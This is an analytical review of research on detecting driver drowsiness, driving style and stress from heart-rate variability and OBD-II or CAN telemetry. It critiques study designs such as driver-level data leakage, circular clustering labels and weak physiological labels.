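Accuracy also varies widely between drivers. In the study by Styanidis and colleagues, accuracy on unseen drivers averaged 56%, with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. Such a system could be fairly useful to one driver and wrong more often than right for another. Part of the spread arose because some participants were almost always in one of the two states, which makes their individual scores unstable.

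### What the older studies agree on

The 18 studies that Lu and colleagues reviewed had between 2 and 86 participants, and half had fewer than ten. Reported detection accuracy ranged from 44% to 100%. The 100% came from Murugan and colleagues (2020), whose system distinguished normal from drowsy driving in a simulator study of ten people. They tested it on a quarter of the data but didn't separate the drivers, so the same person's data could be in both the training and test sets. The system was only 58% accurate when it had to choose among five states that also occur on real roads, including two kinds of inattention.

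The most encouraging result on unseen drivers came from Vicente and colleagues (2016). Their system detected 59% of drowsy minutes and correctly classified 98% of the others as not drowsy. The data came from 19 people, about half of them in a simulator and half on real roads during a working day, and outside observers supplied the labels. Because the results combine both settings, we can't tell how well the system did on the road alone. Still, they suggest that heart signals contain some information about drowsiness that carries over to new people, at least when an observer can see the drowsiness.

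The review also found that studies contradict one another about how HRV changes with fatigue. Counting the results that Lu and colleagues list shows where the contradictions lie:

| Measure | Studies where it rose with fatigue | Studies where it fell | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDNN | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| RMSSD | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| pNN50 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| LF power | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| HF power | 2 | 1 | 1 |
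| LF/HF | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Every decrease in the first five rows comes from a single study of two drivers. Without it, the evidence mostly suggests that heart rate variability increases with fatigue. The disagreement over LF/HF is more serious. The ratio rose in the two largest road studies, although the traditional theory predicts that it should fall.

*Deriving heart rate variability indices from cardiac monitoring* (Buendia, Forcolin and colleagues, 2019), one of those two studies, is the most detailed analysis of how heart signals change with sleepiness on the road. It examined more than 3,500 five-minute stretches of driving by 76 people on a Swedish motorway. Each person drove in the morning, evening and at night, with a test leader in the car. As sleepiness ratings rose, heart rate fell and overall heart rate variability increased. The choice of method for removing faulty beats did not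 significantly affect how well the measures separated alert drivers from sleepy ones.

LF power also rose, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that sleepy drivers in real traffic were stressed from trying to avoid an accident. Lu and colleagues doubt explanations of this kind because LF power does not directly measure sympathetic activity.

Several of the team's choices made the pattern easier to see than it would be in a car. They recruited healthy, experienced drivers and dropped five of the original 81 for having too many faulty beats. To separate the two groups, they left out every stretch with a KSS rating of 7, which a real driver passes through on the way to 8. They also discarded the first ten minutes of each drive, when HRV was unusually unstable. These choices are reasonable for studying physiology, and the team did not test a detector.

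A clear difference between group averages can be nearly useless for judging one person. Suppose heart rate averages 70 beats a minute in alert windows and 67 in sleepy ones, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. With 1,000 independent windows of each kind, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Yet a program that labeled every window below 68.5 as sleepy and the rest as alert would classify only 56% of them correctly, because the two groups overlap so much.

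The road data show the same thing. In *Heart Rate Variability for Driver Sleepiness Classification in Real Road Driving Conditions* (2019), an earlier paper by Persson's team on 86 drivers, nearly all of the 24 HRV measures differed significantly between sleepiness levels, but the classifier that used them was 61% accurate with three classes. These results are consistent both with Buendia's team calling HRV promising in 2019 and with Persson's team concluding two years later that classification of unseen drivers "is poor".

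### Have newer studies overtaken these results?

Persson and colleagues' figures are now five years old and come from four standard classifiers using conventional HRV measures. Better sensors or software might have improved on them since.

Another road experiment from the same year, reported in *Detecting Driver Sleepiness Using Consumer Wearable Devices* (2021), used cheaper sensors. Its 43 participants wore consumer chest bands and drove with and without partial automation, both rested and sleep-deprived. Given one sleepy and one alert episode, the classifier ranked the sleepy one higher 76% of the time. This rose to 88% when the classifier also used driving time and whether it was day or night.

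A clock provides that extra information without any heart sensor. It may also have helped more in the experiment than it would in everyday use, because if the sleep-deprived drives took place mostly at night, the hour alone was nearly enough to identify them. Partial automation had little effect on the relation between HRV and sleepiness, which is an advantage over steering data.

*Exploiting heart rate variability for driver drowsiness detection using wearable sensors* (2025) reports a higher figure, 86% accuracy, for a random forest using wrist-sensor data from real driving. The system sends pulse data from the wearable to a phone and then to a cloud server. Its accuracy is almost the same as the two-class result from 2021. The paper does not present the 86% as a result on unseen drivers, so it is not evidence of progress on that harder test.

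The other published figures also make the 86% accuracy less impressive. Precision, the share of flagged windows that were correct, was 87%, and sensitivity was 94%. If both refer to drowsy windows, about 69% of the test windows must have been drowsy, so always answering "drowsy" would have been right that often. The classifier would also have wrongly flagged about three in ten alert windows.

The best recent result on unseen people comes from a laboratory. In *Tracking Vigilance While Driving*, Duverger, Moser and colleagues (2026) kept 12 healthy young adults awake for 30 hours. Participants stayed seated in dim light at a steady temperature, ate equal snacks every hour, and drove a simulator for half an hour every two hours. The researchers then trained four classifiers to distinguish each person's first drive from their last. On people left out of training, the classifiers were 86% to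 91% accurate.

That is far above 44%, but the task was much easier. The team compared only the first and last drives and left out those in between, where a warning system would have to detect when sleepiness had become dangerous. The two drives also differed in time of day and in how long the person had been sitting in the laboratory. Duverger and colleagues say the result is not direct evidence of drowsiness detection in real driving.

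The scaling also helped the classifiers, because it expressed each HRV value as a distance from that person's own average over both drives. If a driver's heart beats 72 times a minute when rested and 66 times when tired, the average is 69, so the rested windows fall above it and the tired ones below. The classifier only has to learn which side means tired. A car at the start of a trip has no tired drive to include in the average. Scaling an alert drive by itself would put about half of its windows below the average, where they could look tired.

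Vaussenat and colleagues also report high accuracy on unseen people, averaging 85.8% in their simulator. The labels for that test came from a score based on eye closure, yawning, blinking and posture. The classifier's inputs included camera measurements of eye closure, blinking, yawning and head position, so it could largely reconstruct the labels without heart data. The 85.8% is therefore little evidence of how well heart signals detect drowsiness.

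A different kind of study asks whether the same heart signals indicate drowsiness when its cause changes. Wang, Ayas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors*, compared four sets of recordings, none from real roads:

- 27 people supervised a monotonous, partly automated drive, and observers judged their drowsiness from video. Each extra beat a minute went with about 17% higher odds of being drowsy.
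- 63 people had slept for less than six hours and rated themselves on the KSS. Each extra beat went with about 6% lower odds. (The published estimate has lost its minus sign, but its confidence interval runs from −0.11 to −0.01.)
- 42 people did mental tasks during a long automated drive and also rated themselves. Heart rate dropped out of the final model, and a higher RMSSD went with drowsiness.
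- 12 people exercised without driving at all. Each extra beat went with about 15% higher odds of being in the "fatigued" recording, which is unsurprising just after exercise.

These results are a reason not to assume that a slower heart always means a sleepier driver. But they do not show that the cause of drowsiness reversed the effect, because the labelling method changed along with the cause. Heart rate rose with drowsiness in the two sets that did not use self-ratings and fell in one of the two that did. Wang and colleagues found a higher heart rate with drowsiness in the four sets combined, but that finding depends partly on people who had just exercised.

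Road data give some support to the idea that heart-based detection depends on what made the driver drowsy. In *Heart rate variability as an indicator for driver fatigue*, 89 people drove a 180-kilometre route four times, and HRV measures differed in how they responded to the time of day and to the time spent driving. A classifier trained on drivers who are short of sleep may therefore do worse on drivers tired from a long drive.

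New recordings could help researchers study this, although the latest public collection is again from a simulator. For *UL-DD*, Bodaghi, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) recorded 19 people with wristbands, cameras and grip sensors, and collected KSS ratings every four minutes. Each session lasted 40 minutes, for a total of 1,400 minutes, so the data include gradual changes as well as clearly alert and clearly drowsy states. The participants were 25 to 40 years old, had no sleep disorders or heart conditions, and had avoided caffeine for ten hours.

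None of these newer studies repeats the 2021 test of unseen drivers on real roads with more than one degree of sleepiness. Their higher scores come from easier tests, so they do not replace the 44% result. That figure is not an upper limit on what heart signals can achieve, since none of these studies ran a more modern classifier on the same road data.

### What else changes the heartbeat

A confounder is something other than sleepiness that changes the signal and can be mistaken for sleepiness. Some confounders, such as age and sex, are fairly stable in one person. According to Vaussenat and colleagues, SDNN declines by about 3–4% per decade after the age of 30, so a person's value would be 11–15% lower at 70 than at 30. One study in Lu and colleagues' review found that a model built for one age group did not suit another. Another study found that more HRV measures changed with fatigue in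 men than in women, so a detector could also work better for one sex.

Illness and medication can make a driver still harder to assess. Beta blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure and heart disease, slow the heart. Atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder, makes the intervals between beats irregular, which can raise RMSSD whether or not the driver is drowsy. A pacemaker may control the heart rate. It is hard to tell from the experiments how often this would matter, because so many of them included only healthy people. Duverger and colleagues screened out people with sleep, neurological, psychiatric and cardiovascular disorders, and also discarded any interval that corresponded to a heart rate below 40 or above 120 beats per minute.

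Other confounders change within a day or even a single trip. Persson and colleagues name posture, distress, boredom and relaxation. A driver who leans back on an empty road may be bored and relaxed but wide awake. Stress can raise the heart rate and hide sleepiness. Caffeine is especially hard to account for because tired people drink coffee to stay awake, which changes both their heart signal and their sleepiness. Carmakers can't forbid coffee for ten hours as experimenters can.

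### Does personal calibration solve the problem?

The usual response is to have the car learn what is normal for each driver. The simplest calibration subtracts a driver's alert baseline from every new reading, so that a naturally slow heart rate is no longer mistaken for drowsiness. This removes much of the effect of age, sex and stable health conditions. It should help Carla in the earlier example, whose alert heart rate of 78 matched Ben's when he was sleepy.

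Persson and colleagues had already tried using a personal baseline, taken from periods when the driver's KSS rating was below 5. Their classifier still reached only 44% on unseen drivers, so stable differences between people were not the whole problem. A baseline may set everyone's alert readings to zero, but people's hearts still respond to sleepiness in different ways. Ben's heart sped up, so his corrected reading would move in the wrong direction.

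A baseline also has to come from a time when the driver is known to be alert. Persson's team used ratings that drivers gave every five minutes, which few people would tolerate in everyday driving. Vicente and colleagues instead used the first three minutes of the drive, but if a driver starts out exhausted, this method records exhaustion as normal. Buendia and colleagues discarded the first ten minutes because HRV was too unstable, so those minutes may be a poor baseline even for a fully awake driver.

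A driver's heart rate can also fall during a trip for reasons other than drowsiness. Suppose a driver leaves work after an argument, and their heart rate settles from 78 to 70 beats per minute over the next half hour on a quiet road. A system that compares the driver with the start of the trip will register the same eight-beat fall as in the motorway example at the beginning, although this driver has only calmed down. Using an average from many earlier trips would reduce this error, but Lu and colleagues point out that a person's baseline can change over time.

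A more ambitious approach would train a separate classifier for each driver, using labelled examples of that person alert and sleepy. It could learn that Ben's heart speeds up. Styanidis and colleagues recommend personal models, and the higher scores for familiar drivers seem to support them. However, many of those scores come from windows of the same drives that supplied the training data, so they do not establish that a model trained on Monday's drive would work on Friday, when the driver has slept differently, had more coffee and sat in another position.

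A fair test would train a model on data from some days and test it on data from later days, over weeks or months. The studies Lu and colleagues reviewed measured each participant on only one or two days. A personal model would also need examples of its owner driving while dangerously sleepy, which a manufacturer can't safely ask a customer to provide.

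## What does vehicle telemetry show about drowsiness and driving style?

Vehicle telemetry comes from the car's own sensors, which measure speed, pedal use and steering on every trip without the driver having to wear electrodes or keep a watch charged. But a drowsiness or driving-style system that relies on an adapter on the OBD-II port receives rather few of these measurements.

The OBD-II standard sets the number of bytes in each reply, which limits how small a change a reading can show:

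| Value | Range | Smallest step |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle speed | 0–255 km/h | 1 km/h |
| Engine speed | 0–16,384 rpm | 0.25 rpm |
| Engine load | 0–100% | 0.4% |
| Throttle position | 0–100% | 0.4% |
| Air flow into the engine | 0–655 g/s | 0.01 g/s |

Cars don't have to support every item on the standard list, and the sampling rate depends on the car, the adapter and how many values the software requests. Sağbaş (2026), in *Temporal and modal contributions to smartphone-based multimodal driving behavior classification*, read nine values from a Volkswagen Golf once a second through a cheap Bluetooth adapter. At 110 km/h, a car travels 31 metres between readings. The phone that stored the data sampled its own motion sensors 50 times a second.

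The standard list lacks steering angle, brake pressure, sideways acceleration and lane position. This is a serious gap for detecting drowsiness, because on a motorway with cruise control on, speed, engine speed and throttle can look the same whether the driver is awake or asleep. Steering angle has to come from the CAN bus, and lane position from a forward-facing camera that tracks the lane markings. A phone can detect a sudden swerve, but its satellite positioning is usually off by metres, which is too inaccurate to measure the relevant drifts of tens of centimetres.

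### Steering and lane position

Staying in a lane takes constant small corrections. A car travelling at 110 km/h and pointing half a degree off the direction of the lane drifts sideways at about 27 centimetres a second. If the driver notices after half a second, the car has drifted 13 centimetres and needs only a slight turn of the wheel. After two seconds it has drifted 53 centimetres. A car 1.8 metres wide that started in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane would reach the line in 3.2 seconds. A drowsy driver who notices late will therefore make fewer small corrections and more large ones, which is the pattern the EU rules describe.

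Engineers measure steering corrections by counting reversals. A reversal happens when the wheel turns one way by at least a chosen angle and then back by at least the same angle. With a limit of 2°, a driver whose wheel moves through 0, 2, −1, 2, −2 and 1 degrees makes four reversals. A second driver, whose wheel moves through 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −8 and 1 degrees, makes one, which is large and late. With a limit of 5°, the first driver makes none and the second still makes one. Which driver has more reversals depends on the limit, so a count means little without it, and a detector needs to track small and large corrections separately.

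The usual measure of lane keeping is the standard deviation of lane position (SDLP):

SDLP = √[ Σ(yᵢ − mean y)² ÷ (N − 1) ]

Here yᵢ is the car's distance from the centre of the lane at each of N moments. Positions of 10, −10, 15, −15 and 0 centimetres give an SDLP of 13 centimetres. A slow drift followed by an overcorrection, such as 0, 15, 30, 45 and −20 centimetres, gives an SDLP of 25 centimetres. A driver who stays exactly 30 centimetres to the right of centre has an SDLP of zero, because SDLP measures variation around the car's average position.

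Several things besides drowsiness change these numbers. A side wind pushes the car off course and makes the driver correct sharply, which raises SDLP and adds large steering movements. Rough surfaces shake the wheel. Bends require steering, and many alert drivers deliberately cut the corner, which makes their lane position vary. Software can subtract the steering that a bend requires, but only if it has data on the road's shape.

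Lane-keeping assistance is worse because it can hide drowsiness. It steers the car back towards the middle of the lane, so SDLP can stay low while the driver nods off. Deans and colleagues cite a review for the US road safety regulator that considered steering an unsuitable sign of drowsiness in cars that steer themselves.

Carmakers have tried to correct for some of these disturbances. Mercedes-Benz introduced a steering-based system in 2009 that also uses more than 70 other parameters, including crosswinds, the smoothness of the road and how often the driver touches the controls. Volvo's lane-based system avoided slow traffic by switching on at 65 km/h and staying active only above 60 km/h. It also needed visible lane markings. Both choices make sense on a motorway, but a minimum speed like Volvo's excludes most city driving, including that of bus drivers.

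Deans and colleagues describe vehicle-based detection as generally less accurate than methods based on cameras or body signals. They expect the most robust built-in systems to combine vehicle data with a driver-facing camera, as the DS 7 Crossback has done since 2018. This seems right, since different things interfere with each source, such as crosswinds with vehicle data and sunglasses with the camera.

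### Heart signals as labels for driving data

Telemetry can also be combined with an ECG. In *Enhancing Driver Safety*, Ekinci, Kahraman and Oturakci (2025) recorded both from nine people driving in real traffic and reported 85% accuracy in classifying drowsiness into three levels. The telemetry came from the vehicle's CAN data and included steering angle, steering torque, brake use and sideways acceleration. One of the three researchers works for the Turkish carmaker Tofaş.

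The ECG supplied the labels, and the classifiers predicted them from the CAN data alone. This design is sensible for a carmaker because customers would not need electrodes, but the results can only be as good as the labels.

The drowsiness labels are doubtful because Ekinci and colleagues based them on heartbeats, without asking drivers how sleepy they were. Every three minutes, they calculated the LF/HF ratio and derived an index of sympathetic activity. They labelled a rounded value of 0 or 1 "not drowsy", 2 "slightly drowsy" and 3 or more "drowsy". Sympathetic activity normally falls as people fall asleep, so this scale runs in the opposite direction. They suggest that a tired body may activate itself to stay awake. That can happen, but they also cite the index's documentation, which links high values to mental effort, stress or alertness. A wide-awake driver in heavy traffic could end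 up in the "drowsy" class.

The heartbeat data may also have had gaps. In a sample, the intervals between beats ranged from 0.28 to 23.19 seconds. A person could not keep driving with a 23-second pause between heartbeats, so the software must have missed beats. Unless later processing removed these gaps, they would have distorted the index.

The 85% is the accuracy of the best classifier, a random forest, on its training data. On validation data it was right 80% of the time in the comparison of all five classifiers, though another passage gives 83%. Of the 21,811 validation samples, 14,318 were "not drowsy", so always answering "not drowsy" would have been right 66% of the time. The random forest correctly classified 97% of the "not drowsy" samples and 65% of the "drowsy" ones, but only 39% of the "slightly drowsy" ones, which an early warning depends on detecting.

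Ekinci and colleagues report no test on unseen drivers, and their validation figures may not even show how well the system would work on a new trip by the same driver. The car's data was recorded every half second and each label covered three minutes, so 360 consecutive samples shared one label. Ten hours of driving produced about 72,000 samples but only about 200 labelled periods. If the team split the samples at random, nearly every validation sample had close neighbours from the same three minutes in the training data.

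Engine speed, vehicle speed and engine torque were the most useful inputs, more so than any steering input. A classifier could use them to recognise a particular stretch of driving, such as three minutes at a steady 90 km/h in fifth gear, and match it to its label. It could also have learned to associate busy traffic with a high stress index. Three men drove for 380 of the 600 minutes, so the results depend heavily on their habits and routes.

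### Harsh braking from whole-number speeds

Driving style suits OBD-II data better, because speed alone is enough to estimate how hard a car accelerates and brakes. With speed v in km/h and time t in seconds:

acceleration = (v₂ − v₁) ÷ [3.6 × (t₂ − t₁)]

A car that slows from 60 to 48 km/h in one second decelerates at 12 ÷ 3.6 = 3.3 m/s², or 0.34 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²). Singh and Sharma (2025), in *Revving up insights*, put the limit of normal braking at 2.74 m/s², or 0.28 g, so this braking counts as harsh, whether the driver was following too closely or a child ran into the road.

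Whole-number readings add an error. If the car rounds to the nearest km/h, each reading can be off by up to half a unit and the difference between two readings by up to one. The real deceleration in the example could lie anywhere between 3.1 and 3.6 m/s². That doesn't matter here, since both values are above the limit. Closer to the limit, rounding can put two stops in the wrong order:

| True speeds (km/h) | True deceleration | Readings | Calculated deceleration | Harsh? |
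|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59.6 to 50.4 | 2.56 m/s² | 60 to 50 | 2.78 m/s² | Yes |
| 60.45 to 50.55 | 2.75 m/s² | 60 to 51 | 2.50 m/s² | No |

Because speed is recorded in whole km/h, rounding can cause a gentler stop to be flagged while a harder one is not. More frequent readings make the error in deceleration worse, because the same 1 km/h is divided by a shorter time. At five readings a second, the error is 1.4 m/s², half the limit for flagging a stop. A driver braking steadily at 1 m/s² would appear to alternate between 0 and 1.4 m/s². Averaging over several seconds reduces the error but also makes short, hard stops look gentler. If a driver brakes at 6 m/s² for half a second and then releases the pedal, the average over one second is only 3 m/s².

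Delayed readings also cause errors. If the second speed reading arrives 1.2 seconds after the first and the software assumes one second, the calculated deceleration is 20% too high. An accelerometer avoids the problems of calculating acceleration from speed readings and also measures cornering, but it has to be fixed firmly in a known position.

### Fixed thresholds

A threshold is the easiest method to explain to a driver. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the limit, and small differences near it have large effects. Singh and Sharma penalise sudden braking only above 55 km/h, so the stop from 60 km/h would cost points while an equally hard one from 50 km/h would not. (As printed, their rule covers any acceleration below 2.74 m/s², which would include gentle cruising. A minus sign seems to be missing.)

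Their driving score also subtracts points for an idling engine and for engine load outside 70–80%, which concern fuel use more than safety. Of the three best drivers among the ten, one lost points only for braking at high speed and the other two only for idling. Someone who waits at a red light with the engine running could therefore lose points without driving aggressively.

A count of harsh stops over months can reveal more about a driver's habits than a single stop. Suppose a habitual tailgater brakes harshly six times per 1,000 kilometres and a careful driver twice. On a 100-kilometre trip, the tailgater is about twice as likely to make exactly one harsh stop, so seeing one is weak evidence of which driver it was. Over 5,000 kilometres, the expected counts are 30 and 10, a gap large enough that random variation would rarely make the two drivers look alike. The comparison still fails if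 the careful driver spends those kilometres in city traffic and the tailgater on empty motorways.

Mei, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Driving style classification and recognition methods for connected vehicle control*, note that a driver whose style is ordinary at high speed may be aggressive at a traffic light. A single label for the whole trip would not show this change in style.

### Clustering and circular labels

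Mei and colleagues point out that most driving data are unlabelled, and researchers often use clustering to work without labels. The most common method, K-means, starts with a chosen number of centres. It assigns each row of data to the nearest centre, moves every centre to the average of its rows, and repeats these steps until little changes. The resulting groups have no inherent meaning, so a person has to decide which one to call "aggressive".

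Fadzil, Fadzir and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Behaviour Classification*, used K-means to split public OBD-II data from 19 drivers (about 8,261 rows) into two groups, which they called "safe" and "aggressive". They used six features: speed, acceleration, engine load, and three binary scores for engine speed, throttle position and the ratio of road speed to engine speed. They then trained classifiers to predict the group, using three quarters of the data for training and the rest for testing. The best classifier, AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, was 99.48% accurate.

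This accuracy is almost no evidence that the classifiers can detect aggression, because they received the same six features that K-means had used to create the labels. Suppose K-means groups rows by speed alone, with centres at 40 and 100 km/h. Rows above 70 km/h fall in the faster group, which someone labels "aggressive". A classifier that also receives the speed only has to learn the 70 km/h cutoff. It can score 100% on new rows labelled the same way while classifying everyone driving at motorway speed as aggressive.

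With six features, the dividing line becomes a flat boundary in six dimensions, but the classifier's task is the same. The 99.48% score measures how closely the classifier reproduced a rule that another program had calculated from the same data. Testing on a held-out quarter of the rows doesn't change this, since the rule applies to those rows too. Testing on separate drivers wouldn't change it either, because a classifier that has learned the rule will apply it correctly to any driver.

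The published figures also hint at what the rule was. K-means reports the total squared distance between the rows and their cluster centres, here about 2.9 million, or an average of at least 357 per row. If the team had scaled all six features to a standard deviation of 1, the average could not have exceeded 6. Speed and engine load therefore probably dominated the grouping, because their raw numbers are much larger than those of the other features. If so, "aggressive" may largely mean driving fast or with the engine working hard, which includes going uphill on a motorway.

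Fadzil and colleagues' scores can mistake relaxed driving for aggressive driving. They divide road speed by 220 km/h and engine speed by 8,000 rpm, and treat a ratio of the first result to the second between 0.9 and 1.3 as good. A car cruising in a high gear at 110 km/h and 2,500 rpm has a ratio of 1.6, which gets the score for aggressive driving. They also present the scores as a check on the clusters, although they built the clusters partly from those scores.

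The data also did not fall clearly into two groups. The silhouette index, which runs from −1 to 1, compares how close a row is to its own group with how close it is to the nearest other group. It was 0.45 for two groups and 0.42 for three, so the data support a split into "safe" and "aggressive" only slightly more than a split into three groups.

Fadzil and colleagues describe several earlier studies that also clustered vehicle data and then trained classifiers on the groups, with reported accuracies of 99% and 100%. Clustering is useful for exploring data and finding unusual trips for a person to examine. To show that a group is aggressive, however, researchers need information from outside the clustered features, such as a trained passenger's judgement, video of the traffic ahead or crash records.

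### Supervised classifiers with road and sound data

A supervised classifier can avoid this circularity if people supply the labels. Sağbaş recorded about two hours of driving and labelled it calm (very cautious acceleration and braking), normal, or aggressive (rapid acceleration and harsh braking). When speed was constant, he chose the label from the road conditions and engine speed. Because a person chose the labels, the classifier had to learn more than a formula. However, the labels still describe how the car moved, and the classifier's inputs were measurements of that movement.

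Sağbaş's phone app also looked up each position in OpenStreetMap, a free online map, to find the road type, speed limit, surface and number of lanes. This should help, because 80 km/h is ordinary on a country road but dangerous in a village. He added 13 measures of sound from the phone's microphone, such as loudness and dominant frequency, which can reflect engine and tyre noise.

He cut the recordings into windows of 3 to 9 seconds and compared several types of classifier. The best was a convolutional neural network, which searches a signal for short patterns. With 5-second windows, its accuracy rose as he added data:

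| Data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Engine and speed only | 88.4% |
| Plus motion sensors | 95.1% |
| Plus road data | 95.9% |
| Plus sound | 96.5% |

Most of the gain came from the motion sensors, which record the sideways forces and sudden jolts that OBD-II misses. Adding road data improved the result by the equivalent of about 14 windows out of 1,601, and adding sound by another nine. With 3-second windows, adding sound lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 91.4%. For this dataset, an accelerometer appears well worth adding, but the benefit of road maps and microphones is uncertain.

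All the data came from one driver in one car. Sağbaş used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the windows into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Windows from the same drive could therefore appear in both the training and test sets. He describes the windows as overlapping, which would make this leakage worse by putting near-copies in both sets, but the number of windows multiplied by their length comes to 2.2 hours for every window size. Windows without overlap would give the same total at every size, so near-copies were probably not the main problem.

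With a shared drive, the classifier could still get the label right by recognising the road instead of the driving style. If the driver did most of the aggressive driving on one road, for example, the map data and tyre noise would identify that road. Adding drivers would solve this only if each one drove the same roads in all three styles.

Sağbaş says he did not test other drivers, vehicles or environments. The 96.5% result shows that software could distinguish three ways one person drove a Golf. Another person's normal driving may look like that driver's aggressive driving, especially in a car with a stronger engine. Sağbaş also left out drowsiness because he considers measurements of the driver, such as gaze or eyelid closure, necessary to label it reliably.

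### From driving scores to crashes

Insurers and safety regulators mainly need to know whether drivers with worse scores go on to have more crashes, which high classification accuracy doesn't show. *Driver Profile and Drowsiness Classification* (Valente, 2025), a master's thesis from Lisbon, also clusters trips and then trains classifiers on the clusters. Its abstract describes aggressive behaviour as "strongly linked to accident risk". The link is plausible, since speeding leaves less time to react and lengthens the stopping distance, but a cluster of trips with a lot of speeding and harsh braking can't establish it without crash records for the same drivers.

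A convincing study would score drivers during one period and count their crashes in a later one. The order matters because a crash can change how someone drives, and because the crash itself is recorded as harsh braking. The researchers would also have to adjust for distance, type of road and time of day. A courier who drives 60,000 kilometres a year in a city will have more harsh stops and more crashes than a pensioner who drives 5,000, even if the courier is the safer driver per kilometre.

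Such a study also has to be large. If one driver in twenty crashes in a year, the 19 drivers in Fadzil and colleagues' data would have about one crash between them in that time. A thousand drivers would have about 50, enough to detect a large difference between high and low scores but not to decide whether the limit for harsh braking should be 2.5 or 3 m/s². Researchers can use near misses instead, which are more common than crashes. But if they define a near miss by hard braking, a score based on hard braking will predict it automatically, and the labels are circular again.

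## Can heart rate and telemetry reveal anger, stress or aggression?

The label "aggressive driver" can mean that the driver is physically aroused, feels angry, or drives dangerously, and each of these needs different evidence. A heart sensor can detect arousal. Anger is a feeling, so the best evidence of it is usually what the driver reports. The evidence for dangerous driving is crashes and near misses, and harsh braking is only a rough substitute for them.

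Arousal, anger and dangerous driving often occur without one another. A driver stuck behind a delivery van at 10 km/h can be furious but harmless. Another may tailgate at 130 km/h out of habit, with a resting pulse. A driver whose heart is pounding after a near miss may drive more carefully than usual for the next ten minutes.

### Why a fast heart does not mean anger

Suppose a driver's heart rate rises from 75 to 90 beats a minute. Any of these events could explain it:

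| What happened | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cut in, and the driver is angry | High | Unpleasant |
| The car nearly hit a cyclist, and the driver is frightened | High | Unpleasant |
| The driver's team scored on the radio | High | Pleasant |
| The driver ran to the car | High | Could be either |
| The cabin is hot, and the heart is pumping more blood to the skin | Could be low | Could be either |

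If a rate of 90 is equally likely in an angry driver and a frightened one, then:

odds of anger against fear after the reading = odds before × [P(90 | anger) ÷ P(90 | fear)] = odds before × 1

The reading makes it less likely that the driver is calm and rested, but it does not help to choose between anger and fear.

Extra sensors only partly help to identify anger. Skin conductance, like heart rate, reflects arousal but not valence, and it also rises when the driver sweats in a hot cabin. A camera might estimate valence from the driver's face, which would help to separate anger from joy. But anger and fear are both unpleasant and highly aroused, so they would still look alike. They differ mostly in what the driver thinks has happened, such as whether somebody else is to blame.

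### A difference of two beats a minute

*On the correlation between heart rate and driving style* (Meseguer, Calafate and Cano, 2017) compared heart rate and telemetry directly. One 36-year-old man drove a Kia on fourteen routes around Valencia for 6 hours and 2 minutes (another passage gives 6 hours and 11 minutes). A phone app read speed, engine speed and throttle position through the OBD-II port, and a neural network used the driving data to classify his style every five seconds as quiet, normal or aggressive. A chest strap measured his heart rate, because the smartwatch the team tried first took readings too rarely and drained its battery.

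The driver's heart rate was 2.5–3% higher during aggressive driving than during quiet driving, a difference of about two beats a minute at a heart rate of 75. This was about a third of the standard deviation of his heart rate within each type of road, which was about six beats a minute. If quiet and aggressive driving were equally common and heart rate followed a bell curve in both, the best possible cut-off would classify 57% of moments correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

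The size of the difference is uncertain because Meseguer and colleagues mix up percentages and beats. Their fitted line for city routes rises by 3.05 beats from quiet to aggressive driving, which they also describe as 3.05%. The highway line rises by 8.5 beats over the same range, or about 12%, which does not match the headline figure.

The correlation between heart rate and driving style was 0.10 in the city, 0.07 in the suburbs and 0.42 on highways. Driving style therefore accounted for about 1% of the variation in heart rate in the city and 17% on highways. The highway correlation comes from three trips and may be largely due to one 17-minute spell of aggressive driving after work, when the driver was stressed.

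Other causes can easily mask a difference this small, as two highway trips show. On one, the driver had to stop unexpectedly and get out of the car. His heart rate reached 117 and took several minutes to settle. That rise was about twenty times the reported difference between quiet and aggressive driving. On the other trip, he was getting sleepy and put on loud rock music, which raised his heart rate to 91. The app registered no change in driving style either time.

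The opposite mismatch also occurred in the suburbs, where the driver's heart rate was often higher when the app classified his driving as quiet than when it classified it as normal. The researchers suggest that traffic sometimes forced him to drive gently and that he found this stressful.

In *Exploring the Correlation between Physiological States and Driving Behavior on Highways*, Ji, Flormann and colleagues (2025) recorded ECGs from 22 people who each drove on a highway for 15 minutes. They split the data into 15-second segments. For each segment, they used CAN bus data to label the driving "defensive", "average" or "sporty", and heart rate to label the driver's state "stress" or "relaxation". They found a significant correlation between driving behaviour and physiological state, and both forward and sideways acceleration differed between the two states.

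Because the study defined "stress" by heart rate, this result shows only that heart rate and acceleration were related, not that anyone felt stressed. The relation may also be too weak to be useful. The 330 minutes of data contain about 1,320 segments. If the segments were independent, a correlation of just 0.054 would be statistically significant, even though it would explain only 0.3% of the variation.

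Driving may also affect the body's signals, since braking and steering take physical effort. In *Physiologically Grounded Driver Behavior Classification*, Askari, Ensafdoust and colleagues (2026) used brain, muscle and skin signals from drivers in a simulator to distinguish between braking, accelerating, turning and changing lanes, with 81% accuracy. Three quarters of each two-second window came after the manoeuvre had begun, so the signals partly recorded the driver carrying it out. Hard braking may produce much the same signals whether the driver is angry or is avoiding a child.

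### What the Boston drives proved

Researchers have studied driver stress for longer than driver anger. In *SmartCar*, Healey and Picard (2000) recorded ten 90-minute drives on public roads and used the drivers' questionnaires to sort fifteen events along the route into four stress levels. Their better-known follow-up, *Detecting Stress During Real-World Driving Tasks Using Physiological Sensors* (2005), used 24 drives around Boston. The drivers wore a chest ECG, a breathing belt, a muscle sensor on the shoulder, and skin-conductance sensors on one hand and one foot.

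Healey and Picard defined stress mostly by the route. "Low stress" meant sitting in a parked car with eyes closed, "medium stress" was an uninterrupted stretch of highway, and "high stress" was a busy main street with stop-and-go traffic, cyclists and jaywalkers. They calculated 22 features for each of 112 five-minute segments, then classified each segment with a program trained on the other 111. It got 109 right, which is where their reported accuracy of "over 97%" comes from.

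Two checks supported the labels. On average, drivers rated the rest periods as least stressful and the city as most stressful. Two people who watched the videos also counted the most signs of possible stress in the city. Average stress therefore differed between road types, and so did the bodily signals.

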